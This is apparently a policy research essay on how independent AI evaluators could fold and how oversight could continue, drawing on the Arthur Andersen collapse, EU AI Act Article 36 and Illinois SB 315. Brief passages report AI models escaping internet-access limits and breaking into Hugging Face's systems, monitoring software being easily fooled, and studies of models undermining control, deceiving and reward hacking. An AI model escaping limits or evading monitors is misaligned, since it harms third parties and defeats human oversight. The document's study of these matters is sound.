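Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The company's pledged shares are worth about $75 billion at the listing price, and would be worth $15 billion if the price fell by 80%.

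Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, predicted before the listing that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. That modelled figure covers every kind of charity, and evaluators would get a tiny share of it. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding depends on the share prices of the companies under scrutiny.

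The field's exposure depends on what donors do with their shares. A foundation that sells its Anthropic stock and buys a wide range of other investments no longer depends much on Anthropic's fortunes. The listing makes selling easier, so the field's exposure could fall over the next few years. However, people who expect AI to transform the economy may be reluctant to sell.

Grantmakers have begun to discuss what a crash would do. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of about five commenters reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. This is not a rigorous forecast, but a 10% risk is high enough for an evaluator to plan for. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz,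 the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, were heavily exposed.

Another commenter in Chen's discussion suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less after one. This argument has some merit, since evaluators would have fewer new models to test and more time to test them if AI progress stalled. AI companies would probably also cut pay, which would make it easier for evaluators to hire.

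But share prices can fall for reasons that don't reduce the danger. Chen mentions that the government could shut Anthropic down in favour of a competitor. Cheap models from rivals could also destroy the leading companies' profits while spreading the technology further. In either case donors would have less to give while powerful models remained in use, and a company short of cash might also cut its own safety staff.

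### How long reserves would last

An invented example shows why links between donors matter. Suppose an evaluator spends $1.5 million a month, its income exactly covers this, and it has $18 million in reserve. Its runway after losing a donor is:

runway = reserves ÷ (monthly costs − remaining monthly income)

If a donor who provides 70% of the income leaves, the evaluator is short by $1.05 million a month, and its reserves last about 17 months. If another donor provides 20% of the income and owns shares in the same AI company as the first, a crash could drive both away. The gap would then be $1.35 million a month, and the reserves would last about 13 months, four fewer than a board would have expected if it had treated the donors as unconnected.

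Losing free model time can have the same effect as losing a donor. If an AI company had been giving this evaluator $300,000 of model time a month and stopped when the 70% donor left, the evaluator's monthly costs would rise to $1.8 million. The monthly gap would again be $1.35 million, and the runway 13 months. METR's free model time therefore makes its finances depend partly on AI companies.

These estimates are optimistic because they assume the evaluator will spend all its money. If the board set aside $3 million for an orderly wind-down, the two runways would shrink to about 14 and 11 months. Applicants to the AI Safety Fund's second round waited about a year between the call for proposals and the awards, so 11 months may not be enough to replace a large donor.

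The evaluator could also cut its costs to $1 million a month after the 70% donor left, which would make its full reserves last almost 33 months. But salaries probably make up most of an evaluator's costs, and a team of specialists may be as hard to shrink as the Center for AI Policy was.

### When two evaluators share a donor

Shared donors also make it more likely that several evaluators will close at the same time. Suppose two evaluators each have a 10% chance of closing in any year. If their risks are independent, the chance that both close in the same year is 10% of 10%, or 1%, but if they share donors, the chance is higher.

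Now suppose that both would close if they lost one shared donor, who has an 8% chance of leaving each year. Each also has a separate risk of about 2% from its own problems, which keeps its total risk at 10%. The chance that both close is now about 8%.

| In a given year | Independent risks | One shared donor |
|---|---|---|
| Each evaluator's own risk of closing | 10% | 10% |
| Neither closes | 81% | 88% |
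| Exactly one closes | 18% | 4% |
| Both close | 1% | 8% |

Years without a closure are more common when two evaluators share a donor, so an observer who saw several in a row might conclude that the evaluators were safer than they were. The important difference is that a shared donor also makes both more likely to close together. If only one closes, the other can hire some of its staff and take over some of its tests, but if both close, their staff and unfinished work have nowhere obvious to go.

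If each evaluator had enough reserves to give it an even chance of surviving the donor's exit, and those chances were independent, the risk of both closing would drop from 8% to about 2%.

METR has many donors and Redwood seems to have one dominant funder, so the same funding shock would affect them differently. But they were the outside investigators of one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026, and if both closed at once, few groups with comparable experience would remain.

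### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In that incident, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

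METR and Redwood spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Since then both companies have agreed to longer arrangements with embedded assessors. A METR team has had employee-like access at Anthropic since October. Anthropic also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with several other organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

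Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. It will look for this during training, in evaluations and in OpenAI's own use of the models, and will check whether the models' written reasoning would reveal such attempts. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task.

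In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access, but the pilots give much less, as Transluce says in its own announcement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group called Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and that OpenAI acted without being forced to, but agrees that it hasn't kept Altman's promise.

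If Transluce closed halfway through its six-week pilot, another evaluator couldn't send a replacement team until OpenAI had approved each person. OpenAI would presumably keep running its own alignment tests, but nobody from outside would finish checking whether they work. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, meant to build on what Transluce learns in the pilot.

A closure after the pilot would do less damage, but the public would still have only part of the findings. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce closed, that committee would hold the fullest surviving account, and Transluce could no longer press OpenAI to act on it.

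Apollo's work would also be difficult to repeat, because a model changes during training and an evaluator who arrives six months later can't observe the earlier stages. A successor could test saved versions of the model if OpenAI had kept them, but would probably learn less about why the developers made particular decisions.

METR's closure would have the widest effect, because METR has embedded staff, or an agreement to embed them, at both companies. Other assessors would remain at OpenAI, but their agreements are narrow and wouldn't automatically expand to cover METR's work. Both companies would also lose an evaluator that already knew their systems. Charnock and colleagues point out that existing access and familiarity let evaluators respond faster after an incident. A successor might have to negotiate its contract during one.

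Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Regular reports would also make a closure easier to notice, because readers would see that one was missing. After a six-week pilot, outsiders have no reason to expect another report, so they may not notice if the evaluator quietly stops.

### Are these evaluators independent?

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it, and takes much of the evidence from METR's own disclosures. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom work in the same shared research centre as METR. METR also has only about 35 staff, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and accepts model time worth a lot of money.

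Gyges's argument about METR's donors is weaker. METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. Even if the suspicion is right, METR's financial link to Anthropic is indirect.

Bak-Coleman objects more to the network around METR than to METR itself. One METR board member, for instance, was previously its chief operating officer and a founding adviser to Transluce. Other evaluators' leaders have worked at AI companies or at the charities that fund evaluators. Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict of interest policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Many people who knew about these ties probably would.

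An older essay, *The AI Eval Political Economy*, notes that the foundations that fund evaluators often also fund groups that lobby for evaluations, so opponents can easily portray this as lobbying for a sister organisation's income. The essay recommends a stricter separation, in which commercial evaluators run the tests and government institutes or civil society groups commission them.

METR's reply is essentially its policy of refusing company money, seeking a wide range of donors, and promising to disclose in its reports any conflicts it can't remove. It has also published findings that AI companies are unlikely to have welcomed. A METR researcher defeated Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort, and NPR reports that METR's recent assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research alarmed people in the field.

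The finding that Anthropic's monitoring was easy to fool is better evidence of independence than the finding that AI greatly speeds up the company's research. *The AI Eval Political Economy* notes that frightening results about what a model can do may help its developer, because they make the product look powerful. The research finding could therefore impress investors as well as worry the public, while the monitoring finding gives Anthropic much less to boast about.

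The alternatives have conflicts of their own. By hiring Accenture, Anthropic avoids the network of foundations and former colleagues, but it is paying for its own review. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets the second condition depends on how much the contract matters to the people who run it. A government agency would depend less on AI companies, but it could come under political pressure.

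On balance, the critics have shown that METR and its peers are closer to AI companies than a financial auditor would be allowed to be, but not that these ties have changed any finding. Even without proof of influence, the dispute could reduce trust in evaluators, and if donors began to see them as compromised, it could help cause some to close.

Gyges gives the least weight to the objection that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. That objection may matter most for an evaluator's survival, because an evaluator can't write a report without access, whereas donors with AI shares may or may not influence one.

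### Are staff and access at greater risk than money?

At the moment the field has plenty of money. Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from its main donor alone, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, and it advises dozens of other funders. If METR spent $1.5 million a month, like the invented evaluator, $71 million would cover almost four years. METR doesn't look likely to run out of cash soon, although commitments are only promises and it plans to take on ambitious new projects.

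AI safety funders are short of people who can decide where the money goes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job. Coefficient Giving had to close one open call for proposals because its staff had no time for it. A good evaluator, particularly a new one that none of these grantmakers knew well, could therefore fail for lack of money even while rich donors were looking for something to fund.

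Losing staff could close even a well-funded evaluator. Six of METR's roughly 35 employees work on its embedded team at Anthropic, so a few resignations in the same month could stop the work there. AI companies can offer far higher pay and a chance to work on the newest models. They also recruit from funders. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving from the largest funder of AI safety to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's models.

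Anthropic's listing could also help evaluators recruit, because employees who have become rich may feel able to take a pay cut. They would bring valuable inside knowledge, but they would need to sell their shares, and critics would still point to their friendships with former colleagues.

Evaluators can lose access faster than they lose money or staff. AI companies granted it voluntarily, and a new chief executive or a political campaign against evaluators could lead a company to withdraw it. OpenAI, for example, decides whether Transluce gets any more access. A company could also reasonably suspend an evaluator's access the same day if attackers used the evaluator to steal the company's secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

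Over the next year or two, losing access or key staff seems a greater danger to METR than losing donors. For Redwood, which has one large grant, losing funding is probably the greater danger. One of these problems can also lead to the others. An evaluator that lost its access would have less to publish, its best staff would look for more interesting work, and its donors would doubt that their money was well spent. By the time it closed, it might well be short of money, and outsiders could easily mistake that for the original cause.

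## Rules for replacing an auditor that stops work

If METR closed, the AI companies it evaluates could mostly decide whether to replace it. Companies on US stock markets must replace a financial auditor that closes, because the law requires them to file audited accounts every year. When Arthur Andersen, the country's fourth-largest accounting firm, collapsed in 2002, about 2,400 of these companies had to find new auditors within months, and the regulator had to keep the stock market working in the meantime.

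The European Union and Illinois have since passed laws that require outside checks on some AI companies. Only the EU's law covers what happens if the organisation doing the checks closes.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 amid an accounting scandal. A month later Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron, and in March 2002 a federal grand jury indicted the firm for obstructing justice.

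Most clients had stayed until then. Kohlbeck, Mayhew and colleagues (2008), in *Competition for Andersen's Clients*, counted fewer than 20 departures in January and February together, but 20 to 40 a week after the indictment and 80 in the week after the trial began in May. A jury convicted Andersen on 15 June. By 1 July it had 100 public clients left, and on 31 August it stopped auditing public companies. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had been too vague and broad, but that was too late to save the audit firm. An AI evaluator's donors and host companies probably wouldn't wait for an appeal either.

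The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, announced emergency measures on 14 March, the day Andersen's indictment became public. Andersen had assured the SEC that it would go on auditing to professional standards (SEC, 2002). *New SEC Rules for Arthur Andersen Audit Clients* (Sonberg, 2002) explained that a company staying with Andersen had to file a letter about each new audit. The letter had to confirm that Andersen had told the company, among other things, that the audit had gone through Andersen's quality controls and that staffing had been continuous enough. The SEC evidently worried that Andersen's staff would leave in the middle of audits.

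A company that left Arthur Andersen could file unaudited accounts on the normal date if it disclosed that they were unaudited. It then had another 60 days to have them audited by another firm, according to Investment Executive's *SEC grants auditor relief to Andersen clients* (2002). The temporary provisions in the SEC's *Requirements for Arthur Andersen LLP Auditing Clients* (2002) expired at the end of that year.

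This relief only postponed the audits. The risk was fairly small because accounts describe the past, so a new auditor can check in June what a company earned the previous year. Investors who know the figures are unaudited can be careful until then.

A similar delay would be riskier with AI. Suppose an evaluator closed a week before a model's release and a regulator gave the developer 60 more days to find another. The model could do a lot of harm before anyone outside the company had tested it, and if the developer had let people download it, nobody could take it back. The regulator would have to decide whether to delay the release too.

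### Where the clients and staff went

The GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, traced 1,085 public companies that left Andersen between October 2001 and December 2002 (GAO 2003). Of these, 938 moved to one of the remaining "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), and the other 147 moved to 52 smaller firms.

| Client's total assets | Clients traced | Moved to a Big Four firm |
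|---|---|---|
| Over $5 billion | 86 | 99% |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 185 | 97% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 116 | 96% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 317 | 92% |
| Under $100 million | 381 | 71% |

GAO traced fewer than half of Andersen's roughly 2,400 public clients, so the percentages for all of them could be somewhat different. But the largest companies clearly thought they had only four firms to choose from. Of these 86 companies, only Global Crossing, a telecoms company, chose a firm outside the four.

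Several firms had considered buying Andersen's whole American audit practice but feared inheriting its liability for Enron. Andersen began selling the practice on 15 April, mostly one office at a time. A buyer hired the office's partners and staff, and reportedly paid Andersen $100,000 per partner to release them from non-compete agreements. Kohlbeck and colleagues found that Big Four firms bought 39 of the 65 offices that had served public clients. PricewaterhouseCoopers bought none, partly because it worried that Andersen's legal problems would come with them.

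When a rival bought an Andersen office, most of the clients still with that office stayed with the buyer (177 of 253 in the study's sample, or 70%). By comparison, Ernst & Young won the largest share of clients whose offices weren't part of a purchase, but that was only 26%. However, 279 of the 674 clients in the sample had already left before their office was sold, or before 15 April in cities where nobody bought the office. If Andersen had started selling offices a month earlier, more clients might have kept their audit teams.

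The researchers couldn't follow individual auditors from job to job, so they assumed that a client that stayed with an acquired office kept much of its old audit team. This is plausible but not certain.

An AI evaluator is closer in size to one of these offices than to the whole of Andersen, so another organisation could hire its whole team fairly easily. A successor would probably fear liability here too, and might refuse to take over a disgraced evaluator's legal entity but still be glad to hire its staff.

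Andersen's collapse also affected audit fees. Clients looking for a new auditor in cities where nobody had bought Andersen's office generally got a discount. Those who declined to follow their office to its buyer paid more than before, and companies with over $1 billion in assets got no discount on the open market. Kohlbeck and colleagues think this was because these clients had fewer firms to choose from. An AI developer that had to replace an evaluator quickly would have even less choice. Higher fees would at least give evaluators a steadier income, though it would come from the companies they evaluate.

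### Did audits get worse?

Andersen's collapse is useful to researchers because its clients had to change auditor. A company that chooses to change auditor may be trying to avoid one who asks difficult questions, so comparing it with companies that keep the same auditor can be misleading.

Zhang, an accounting researcher at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, found that errors in the accounts of former Andersen clients were discovered faster than errors at comparable companies that had kept the same auditor. Zhang attributes this to the fresh look a new auditor takes. Former Andersen clients may also have attracted unusual suspicion after Enron, which could have brought some errors to light whoever the auditor was.

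Blouin, Grein and Rountree, in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, used a different measure, discretionary accruals. A company's profit depends partly on estimates, such as how many customers won't pay their bills. Discretionary accruals are the part of these estimates that the company's circumstances don't explain, so extreme values may mean that managers are adjusting the profit to suit themselves. The study concentrated on companies that had extreme values and had cut their ties with Andersen, and found no significant improvement after the change.

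Other researchers have found that former Andersen clients reported their profits more cautiously in 2002. This could mean that the new auditors were better, or only that they feared being sued over clients they hardly knew. The results may be consistent, because a new auditor may be good at finding old mistakes without changing how a company makes its estimates.

None of these studies suggests that replacing Andersen made audits much worse, and Zhang's study is a reason not to value continuity too highly. An evaluator that has worked with an AI company for years knows where to look for problems, but it may also have stopped questioning some of the company's explanations. A new team with good access might find something the old one missed.

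### What AI evaluation lacks

Andersen's clients were legally required to have an auditor, so hundreds of companies needed a new one and expected to pay. This gave rival firms a strong reason to hire Andersen's staff, who were likely to bring clients with them. AI developers, by contrast, mostly work with evaluators voluntarily, so when an evaluator closes, its staff bring a new employer skills but no guaranteed income.

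American auditors also follow common standards, so a KPMG team could take on an Andersen client without first having to settle what an audit should involve. The team still needed time to learn the client's business, and Andersen's former staff had to learn their new employer's methods. AI evaluators have far fewer common standards, and none yet for embedded assessments.

Several rivals were also big enough to take on a lot of new work. PricewaterhouseCoopers attracted the fewest former Andersen clients of the Big Four and still took 159 of those that GAO traced. Even so, GAO was worried about how few large firms remained. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) reported that the Big Four audited over 78% of US public companies, which accounted for 99% of public companies' sales. In some industries two firms audited more than 70% of the assets. Accounting Today's *An Uncertain, and Scary Future*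 quotes GAO's list of what held smaller firms back, which included a lack of staff, technical expertise and reputation. AI evaluators are far fewer and more specialised than audit firms.

Andersen's clients also had a regulator that could relax its own deadlines on the day the problem became public. No regulator has a comparable role in the voluntary arrangements between AI companies and evaluators.

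### Article 36 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a detailed procedure for replacing a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has authorised to certify products. Some high-risk AI systems need a certificate from one. These include many systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, if official technical standards don't exist or the developer hasn't fully followed them. Some medical devices that contain AI also need one. For most other high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as sorting job applications, developers check their own systems.

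Under Article 36, a notified body that plans to stop this work must tell its national authority and the developers concerned at least a year in advance. If it has to stop unexpectedly, it must tell them as soon as possible.

When a notified body stops work, its certificates can remain valid for nine months, but only if another notified body confirms in writing that it will take responsibility for the systems they cover. The new body must complete a full assessment of each system within those nine months before it issues new certificates. The national authority withdraws the old body's designation, which is its official permission to certify. The authority must also take steps to ensure that someone keeps the old body's files, and must let other EU supervisors see them on request.

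A separate procedure applies when an authority withdraws a notified body's designation because the body is doing its job badly. The body has ten days to tell the developers. Its certificates can again last nine months if another body accepts responsibility in writing, but the authority in the developer's country must also confirm that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The new body has 12 months to finish its assessment, and the authority can extend the old certificates by three months at a time. Certificates that the old body should never have issued do not qualify for the nine months or the extensions.

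Suppose a company sells software that recognises faces in stadium crowds. It receives a four-year certificate on 1 June 2029, and the notified body that issued it stops work on 1 March 2031.

| | Planned closure | Authority withdraws designation |
|---|---|---|
| Company must hear by | 1 March 2030 | 11 March 2031 |
| Certificate ends if no other body accepts responsibility | 1 March 2031 | 1 March 2031 |
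| Certificate ends if another body does | 1 December 2031 | 1 December 2031, unless extended |
| New assessment due by | 1 December 2031 | 1 March 2032 |

In the planned closure, the company gets 21 months' warning before its certificate ends. The certificate should have run until mid-2033, so the company loses a year and a half, but most of the closed organisations in earlier sections gave far less warning.

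After a withdrawal, the company could spend three months without a valid certificate even if the new body meets its deadline of 1 March 2032, so the company may need an extension. Article 36 allows additional periods of three months that "shall not exceed 12 months in total", but it isn't entirely clear what that total covers. If it covers only the extensions, the certificate could last until 1 December 2032. If it also includes the first nine months, the certificate could last only until 1 March 2032, which would fit the assessment deadline better.

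The biggest weakness of Article 36 is that no notified body has to accept responsibility for the systems a closed body certified. A careful body may hesitate to vouch for a system it hasn't assessed, just as Andersen's rivals hesitated to take on its liabilities. If the certifier closed because its work was poor, the systems that most need a new assessment may be the ones other bodies are least willing to take on.

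A year's notice may also be hard to give. Staff and clients may leave as soon as they hear about the closure, and a body that is running out of money can't choose to stay open for another year. The Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but it doesn't specifically require them to keep enough money in reserve to close properly.

The rules about information are better. A notified body must give its national authority any relevant documents the authority asks for, including the developer's. Its staff must keep what they learn secret from everyone except that authority. An official could therefore collect the files and question the staff who wrote them before those staff leave. The confidentiality agreements that AI evaluators sign may not include this exception.

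In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. Article 36 has the same wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, as in the original text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36*. But the amended Act makes it easier for more certifiers to become potential successors, because those already working under other EU product laws can in many cases submit a single application for approval under both those laws and the AI Act. Certifiers covered by the new deadline must apply by 28 January 2028.

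Article 36 doesn't cover evaluators of general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT. METR and Apollo Research don't act as notified bodies when they test these models, so they have no duty under this article to give a year's notice or find a successor. Extending the procedure to them wouldn't be simple, because a nine-month grace period suits a product that changes little, and AI companies often replace their models within nine months.

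### What Illinois requires from 2028

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law, SB 315, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets these conditions, whichever is later.

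The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework for managing catastrophic risks, followed it, and met the law's other transparency requirements. The final report must describe any serious failures, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the auditor's methods and list everyone who worked on the audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few such experts, which would make it easier to replace an auditor that stops work, though perhaps not with an equally good one. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, but AI safety has hardly any yet.

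Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but an auditor could still go easy on a client to be hired again the next year.

Illinois therefore creates the same kind of compulsory demand that helped Andersen's clients find new auditors, but the supply will take longer to appear. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026), the field has about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

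### If an auditor closes halfway through

SB 315 has no rule for an auditor that closes during an audit. If a developer hires an auditor in September 2028 and the auditor runs out of money in mid-November, neither has to tell the state. The developer gets no extra time and has no deadline for naming a replacement. The auditor doesn't have to help its replacement or keep its own records.

The Act doesn't set a date by which each year's audit must be finished, so it is unclear when the developer would be breaking the law. The developer could say that it met the Act's requirement to "retain" an auditor in 2028, but hiring one that never finished may not be enough, because the penalty is for failing to have a third party "perform" the audit.

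The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so some developers might rather pay it than rush into a new audit. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and would presumably be lenient with a developer that was honestly looking for a replacement. The law would be fairer if it stated how much time such a developer had, as the SEC did for Andersen's clients.

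The right deadline for replacing an auditor is hard to judge. If it's too short, the few remaining auditors can charge whatever they like, or may have to do the job badly. But a developer that expects a critical report could benefit from its auditor's closure if it has too long to find a new one. One compromise would be to allow extra time only if the developer tells the public that it has no auditor and asks the state for permission, and to publish the reasons for any extension.

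A replacement auditor might have to start from the beginning, because SB 315 lets the developer stop an auditor from taking notes, copying documents or removing them from the developer's offices. These restrictions can protect very sensitive information, but an auditor that closes may then leave its successor almost no records.

If the first auditor discovered in October that the developer had skipped a safety test its framework required, and then closed before writing its report, SB 315 would not require anyone to pass this on. Members of the public can report a serious safety incident to the state, but a skipped test isn't an incident under the law's definition. The whistleblower protections seem to be written for the developer's employees, and the auditor's former staff may have signed confidentiality agreements. The second auditor might not find the same problem.

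### Who keeps the full report

A finished audit should be safer, because the developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". If it withdrew a model in March 2030, it would have to keep a report about that model until March 2035. The law doesn't specify how this rule applies to a report that covers the whole company, as these audits will. A company that always has at least one frontier model deployed might have to keep every report indefinitely.

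The public and the state get a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact what they see too. The law also exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if they "come into the possession" of the state. Legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some of these documents, but they didn't require anyone to hand them over.

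Leaving the full report with the developer has advantages. The developer already has to protect similar secrets, and a large AI company is more likely than a small auditor to exist in five years. If the auditor closes, the developer still has the report. A later auditor should be able to read it in full, because SB 315 gives auditors access to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act.

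But the developer also has the most to gain if a damaging report disappears. The law's penalties cover violations such as failing to publish a required document or to have an audit done, but not failing to keep the full report, although destroying it could break other laws. A copy held by the auditor would be a useful check, but the developer can forbid the auditor to keep its materials, and an auditor that has closed can't be relied on to preserve a copy. Auditors may also have their own reasons to destroy evidence, as Andersen did. US rules introduced after its collapse require auditors of public companies to keep their working papers for seven years, but SB 315 has no such requirement.

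Illinois could reduce this risk without storing the secrets. When an auditor signed its report, it could send the state a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. Nobody could reconstruct the report from the code, but if the developer later produced an altered version, its fingerprint wouldn't match. The fingerprint wouldn't recover a report that the developer had deleted, or help with an unfinished audit. To cover unfinished audits, an auditor would have to send the state regular sealed summaries while it worked, and the state would have to store them securely.

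## Funding and handover plans that could keep oversight going

The laws in the EU and Illinois require some AI companies to get outside checks, but they don't give evaluators the money to stay open or to close in an orderly way. Better funding could make closures rarer. Some evaluators will close anyway, so evaluators also need a plan for handing over their work.

| Source of money | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | In a downturn |
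|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year grants | Foundations and individual donors | Each donor | Signed grants usually continue, but donors may not renew them |
| Endowment | A few large donors, once | Nobody, after the first gift | Income falls with the investments |
| Fees | The AI company under review | The same company | Companies may cut voluntary reviews |
| Pooled fund | Several AI companies | The fund's administrator | Contributions may fall with company spending |
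| Compulsory levy | Every company above a legal threshold | A regulator or a body it supervises | Income holds up unless officials cut it |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Officials | Depends on the budget and who is in office |

### Grants and endowments

Most independent evaluators depend on grants, and donors could make that funding more secure by changing the terms. If three donors each cover a third of an evaluator's costs, with three-year grants that end in different years, only a third of its income is up for renewal in any year. This protects the evaluator if one donor decides not to renew. It helps much less if all three donors own shares in the same AI companies and those shares crash, so the evaluator would still need reserves.

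A donor could also promise a wind-down grant that the evaluator could spend only on closing properly. The board could then keep looking for funding a little longer without spending the money it needs for the handover.

Long grants make it harder for donors to switch to a better organisation, but a break clause would mostly solve this problem. For example, a donor could leave after the first year by paying another six months of its share, which would give the evaluator time to adjust.

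An endowment removes the need for renewals, but it's expensive. Suppose a 30-person evaluator costs $900,000 a month, or $10.8 million a year. If it spends 4% of its endowment each year, it needs $270 million. A 30% fall in its investments would cut the amount it could spend at that rate to about $7.6 million a year. That could happen in an AI crash even if the evaluator held no shares in AI developers, because their suppliers and customers make up a large part of the stock market.

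Endowments can also keep an institution going after it stops being useful, as Sandberg feared might happen to the Future of Humanity Institute. A fund designed to run out would cost less and reduce this risk. At a return of 4% after inflation, about $88 million would support the same evaluator for ten years, after which it would have to persuade donors to fund it again.

### Fees from the companies under review

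AI companies could pay for their own reviews, as they pay their financial auditors. Industry-funded inspection can last a long time. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how, after a fatal steam boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. This was the beginning of TÜV, whose inspectors now check cars and medical devices.

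But a company that chooses its own reviewer may prefer a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors competing for such contracts may end up "rubber stamping" their clients' work. They are more hopeful about payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could instead offer much lower premiums to companies that get credible outside evaluations. They note that this would be hard to arrange because AI risks may be systemic and global. Insurers would also have little reason to care unless the law made AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause.

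There may not be enough demand yet for evaluators to cover their costs with fees. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, wants governments to license private verifiers. Companies could choose whether to use them, and would gain public trust and more legal certainty if they did, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. But Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that speakers on a Fathom panel thought industry demand was still too weak and that venture capitalists were hesitant to invest. Compulsory audits in Illinois should increase demand from 2028.

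Fees would probably also pay for too few new tests. A good test of dangerous abilities helps regulators, other developers and the public, but whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a formal model. In a simplified version, V(I) is the total benefit of spending I on better tests, and V′(I) is the extra benefit from one more dollar. Society should keep spending until the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar of benefit:

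V′(I) = 1

A private test maker that captures only a share α (alpha) of the benefit stops sooner, when:

αV′(I) = 1

Suppose V(I) is 20√I, in millions of dollars. The best amount to spend is then $100 million, but a test maker that captures 30% of the benefit (α = 0.3) spends only $9 million. The size of the gap depends on the formula chosen for the example, but some gap will appear whenever α is less than 1 and each extra dollar brings less benefit than the one before. This is a good reason for companies or governments to share the cost of tests.

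### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would collect money from AI companies and choose and pay the evaluators itself. They suggest each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, the top companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. Evaluators would have to move on from a company after a set period, and would have a protected way to report interference.

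The fund would grow as companies built more data centres, but it would shrink when they built fewer, even if their existing models were still in use. If a company that normally spent $60 billion a year cut this to $30 billion, its contribution would drop from $30 million to $15 million. If the contribution were based on a three-year average of its spending, it would drop only to $25 million in the first year.

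Koivula and Tlaie cited the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent management, but the fund's administrator had already announced its own closure. A new fund would need a rule for replacing its administrator with another independent body. Voluntary contributions would be the bigger weakness, because a company that disliked its assessment could stop paying. Multi-year contracts would at least delay this.

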